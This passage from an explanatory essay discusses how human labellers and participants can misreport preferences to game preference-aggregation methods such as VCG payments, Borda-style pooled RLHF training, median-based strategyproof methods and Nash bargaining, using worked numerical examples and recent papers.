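Economists have another way to make lying expensive, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss that her report imposes on everyone else. Suppose night repair is worth $6 to Ana and avoiding it is worth $4 to Ben. If Ben claims $7, he gets day repair but pays the $6 that Ana loses, which leaves him $2 worse off than if he had told the truth. If he is honest, Ana gets night repair and pays $4. The railway keeps the money, because giving it to Ben would reward him for exaggerating.

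*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) combines these payments with preference learning. Its main example is an electricity grid that asks households to run their heating or washing machines at other times. Few people can put a price on doing their laundry later, but most can say which of two changes they would prefer. The researchers proved that the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions per person, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it.

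The proof assumes that everyone's costs can be measured in money and that the planner knows each person's rationality parameter. Landolt and colleagues show how to estimate this parameter by offering someone the same outcome with two different payments and counting how often she takes the larger one. This estimate works if a person's utility is her money minus her costs. The method then treats a dollar as worth the same to rich and poor, and the planner could not tell from the answers whether it is, even if everyone answered honestly.

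### Strategic labellers

Payments of this kind are rarely practical when thousands of people compare a chatbot's answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that because pooled training follows the Borda count, the people who label the answers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C won with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Nine of the voters ranked B first, C second and A last. If two of them falsely say they prefer A to C, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22 and B wins. But if five of the nine do this, A wins with 25 points, and they get the option they like least.

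*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward function to each labeller and then combine them. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The paper shows that two existing methods are not strategyproof, including the max-min approach, which protects the worst-off group.

One of their examples can be adapted to the railway. Ana cares only about trains and Ben only about quiet. Plan A provides 0.5 of each, and plan B provides 0.75 of trains and no quiet. Plan A has the higher combined score, 1 against 0.75. Ana then pretends to dislike quiet as much as Ben likes it. Their reported feelings about quiet cancel out, so plan A's score falls to 0.5 and plan B wins. Ana gets the plan she prefers by inventing an opinion about something she doesn't care about, which is hard to detect.

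In the worst case, one person who exaggerates can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose ten labellers each value one answer at 1 and a second answer at 0, while an eleventh values the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. If she claims that the second answer is worth 11 to her and the method accepts the claim, it will choose that answer, and the true total value will fall from 10 to 0.1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the highest possible total value. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total value of 9.9. By Gibbard's theorems, a strategyproof method has to follow a single labeller or limit itself to two answers, though it may use a lottery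 to pick the labeller or the pair of answers. It will therefore usually miss the shared second choice and get a total of about 1.

This is a worst-case bound, and extra assumptions can avoid it. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of the labellers' weights on each feature of an answer, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. If three people's weights on a feature are −3, 1 and 2, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 even if the third person claims 100. The possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each labeller provides more data. They have to assume that the trained model can vary each feature independently. That might be reasonable for the length and tone of a chatbot's answers, but it is less reasonable for a railway where reducing noise at night slows the morning service.

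The median is hard to manipulate because it ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier example of answers P and Q, it would favour P, which 60 people slightly preferred, over Q, which the other 40 strongly preferred. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the highest total, but the proof relies on the median being close to the average. In a lopsided population like this one it isn't, however many labellers take part.

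Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a similar trade-off with a different argument. In their model, a method is strategyproof if it uses only the direction of each person's preference on each question and ignores its strength. One such method picks a random person for each question and answers as that person would. They proved that its total utility can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, again because a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with a lot at stake.

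The losses were more modest in data on kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine and chatbot answers, because majorities with mild preferences rarely opposed minorities with strong ones. This is encouraging, but the strength of people's preferences was estimated from their choices using Bradley–Terry models. Someone who has a lot at stake but answers erratically would appear to have weak preferences, so the data may contain more minorities with strong preferences than the estimates show.

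Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof under some conditions. One is that the model reproduces the split among labellers, so that if 60% prefer one answer, it gives that answer 60% of the time. A false label then only moves the model away from what the labeller wants on that question. If training instead pushes the model towards the single highest-scoring answer, as in the Borda example, a false label about A and C can help B win. The strategyproofness result also assumes that people label without error. When labels are noisy, someone with a slight preference can gain influence by answering as if she were certain.

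### Which views depend on honest answers

The view that machines should add up preferences is the most vulnerable to exaggeration, because adding them up requires knowing how much each person has at stake, which is what people have most reason to exaggerate. Fixing equal weights in advance doesn't prevent this, as Ben's false claim of 7 showed. The railway could prevent it by counting only which schedule each person prefers, but it would then be holding a vote instead of adding up preferences.

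Learning the weights from people's moral judgements gives them something else to lie about. If the railway asks Ben how much a night's sleep should count, he can overstate that as well as his loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee holds for any weights that the designer fixes before anyone reports and that don't depend on the reports. The railway could instead ask people in another town, who have nothing to gain. They would probably be honest, though they may know less about living beside a railway. Carla's old schedules are useful for a similar reason, if she made them before anyone planned to learn from them.

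Ben's exaggeration would barely weaken the critics' argument that desires can't settle what people owe each other. If the railway promised his street quiet nights, the promise is in its files, and he can't make it any stronger by moving to a hotel. The critics can also accept that everyone is honest, because even knowing for certain what Ana and Ben have at stake wouldn't settle how to weigh their interests.

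A fair procedure also needs honest participants. In Nash bargaining, Ben can misstate how he would fare without a deal. In the earlier example, the rule chose plan Y, which gave him and Ana a gain of 4 each. If he pretends that slow trains bother him 3 units less than they do, his apparent gains from Y and Z fall from 4 and 8 to 1 and 5. Multiplied by Ana's gains, these give 4 for Y and 5 for Z, so the rule chooses Z, where his true gain is 8 and Ana's is only 1. Gibbard's theorem shows that voting rules for three or more plans are also open to manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats collecting feedback as a design problem, in which a developer has to choose incentives, sampling and an aggregation rule that still work when people try to game them. Limiting the ballot to two plans would be enough to keep the town's votes honest, but someone at the railway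 would have to choose the two plans.
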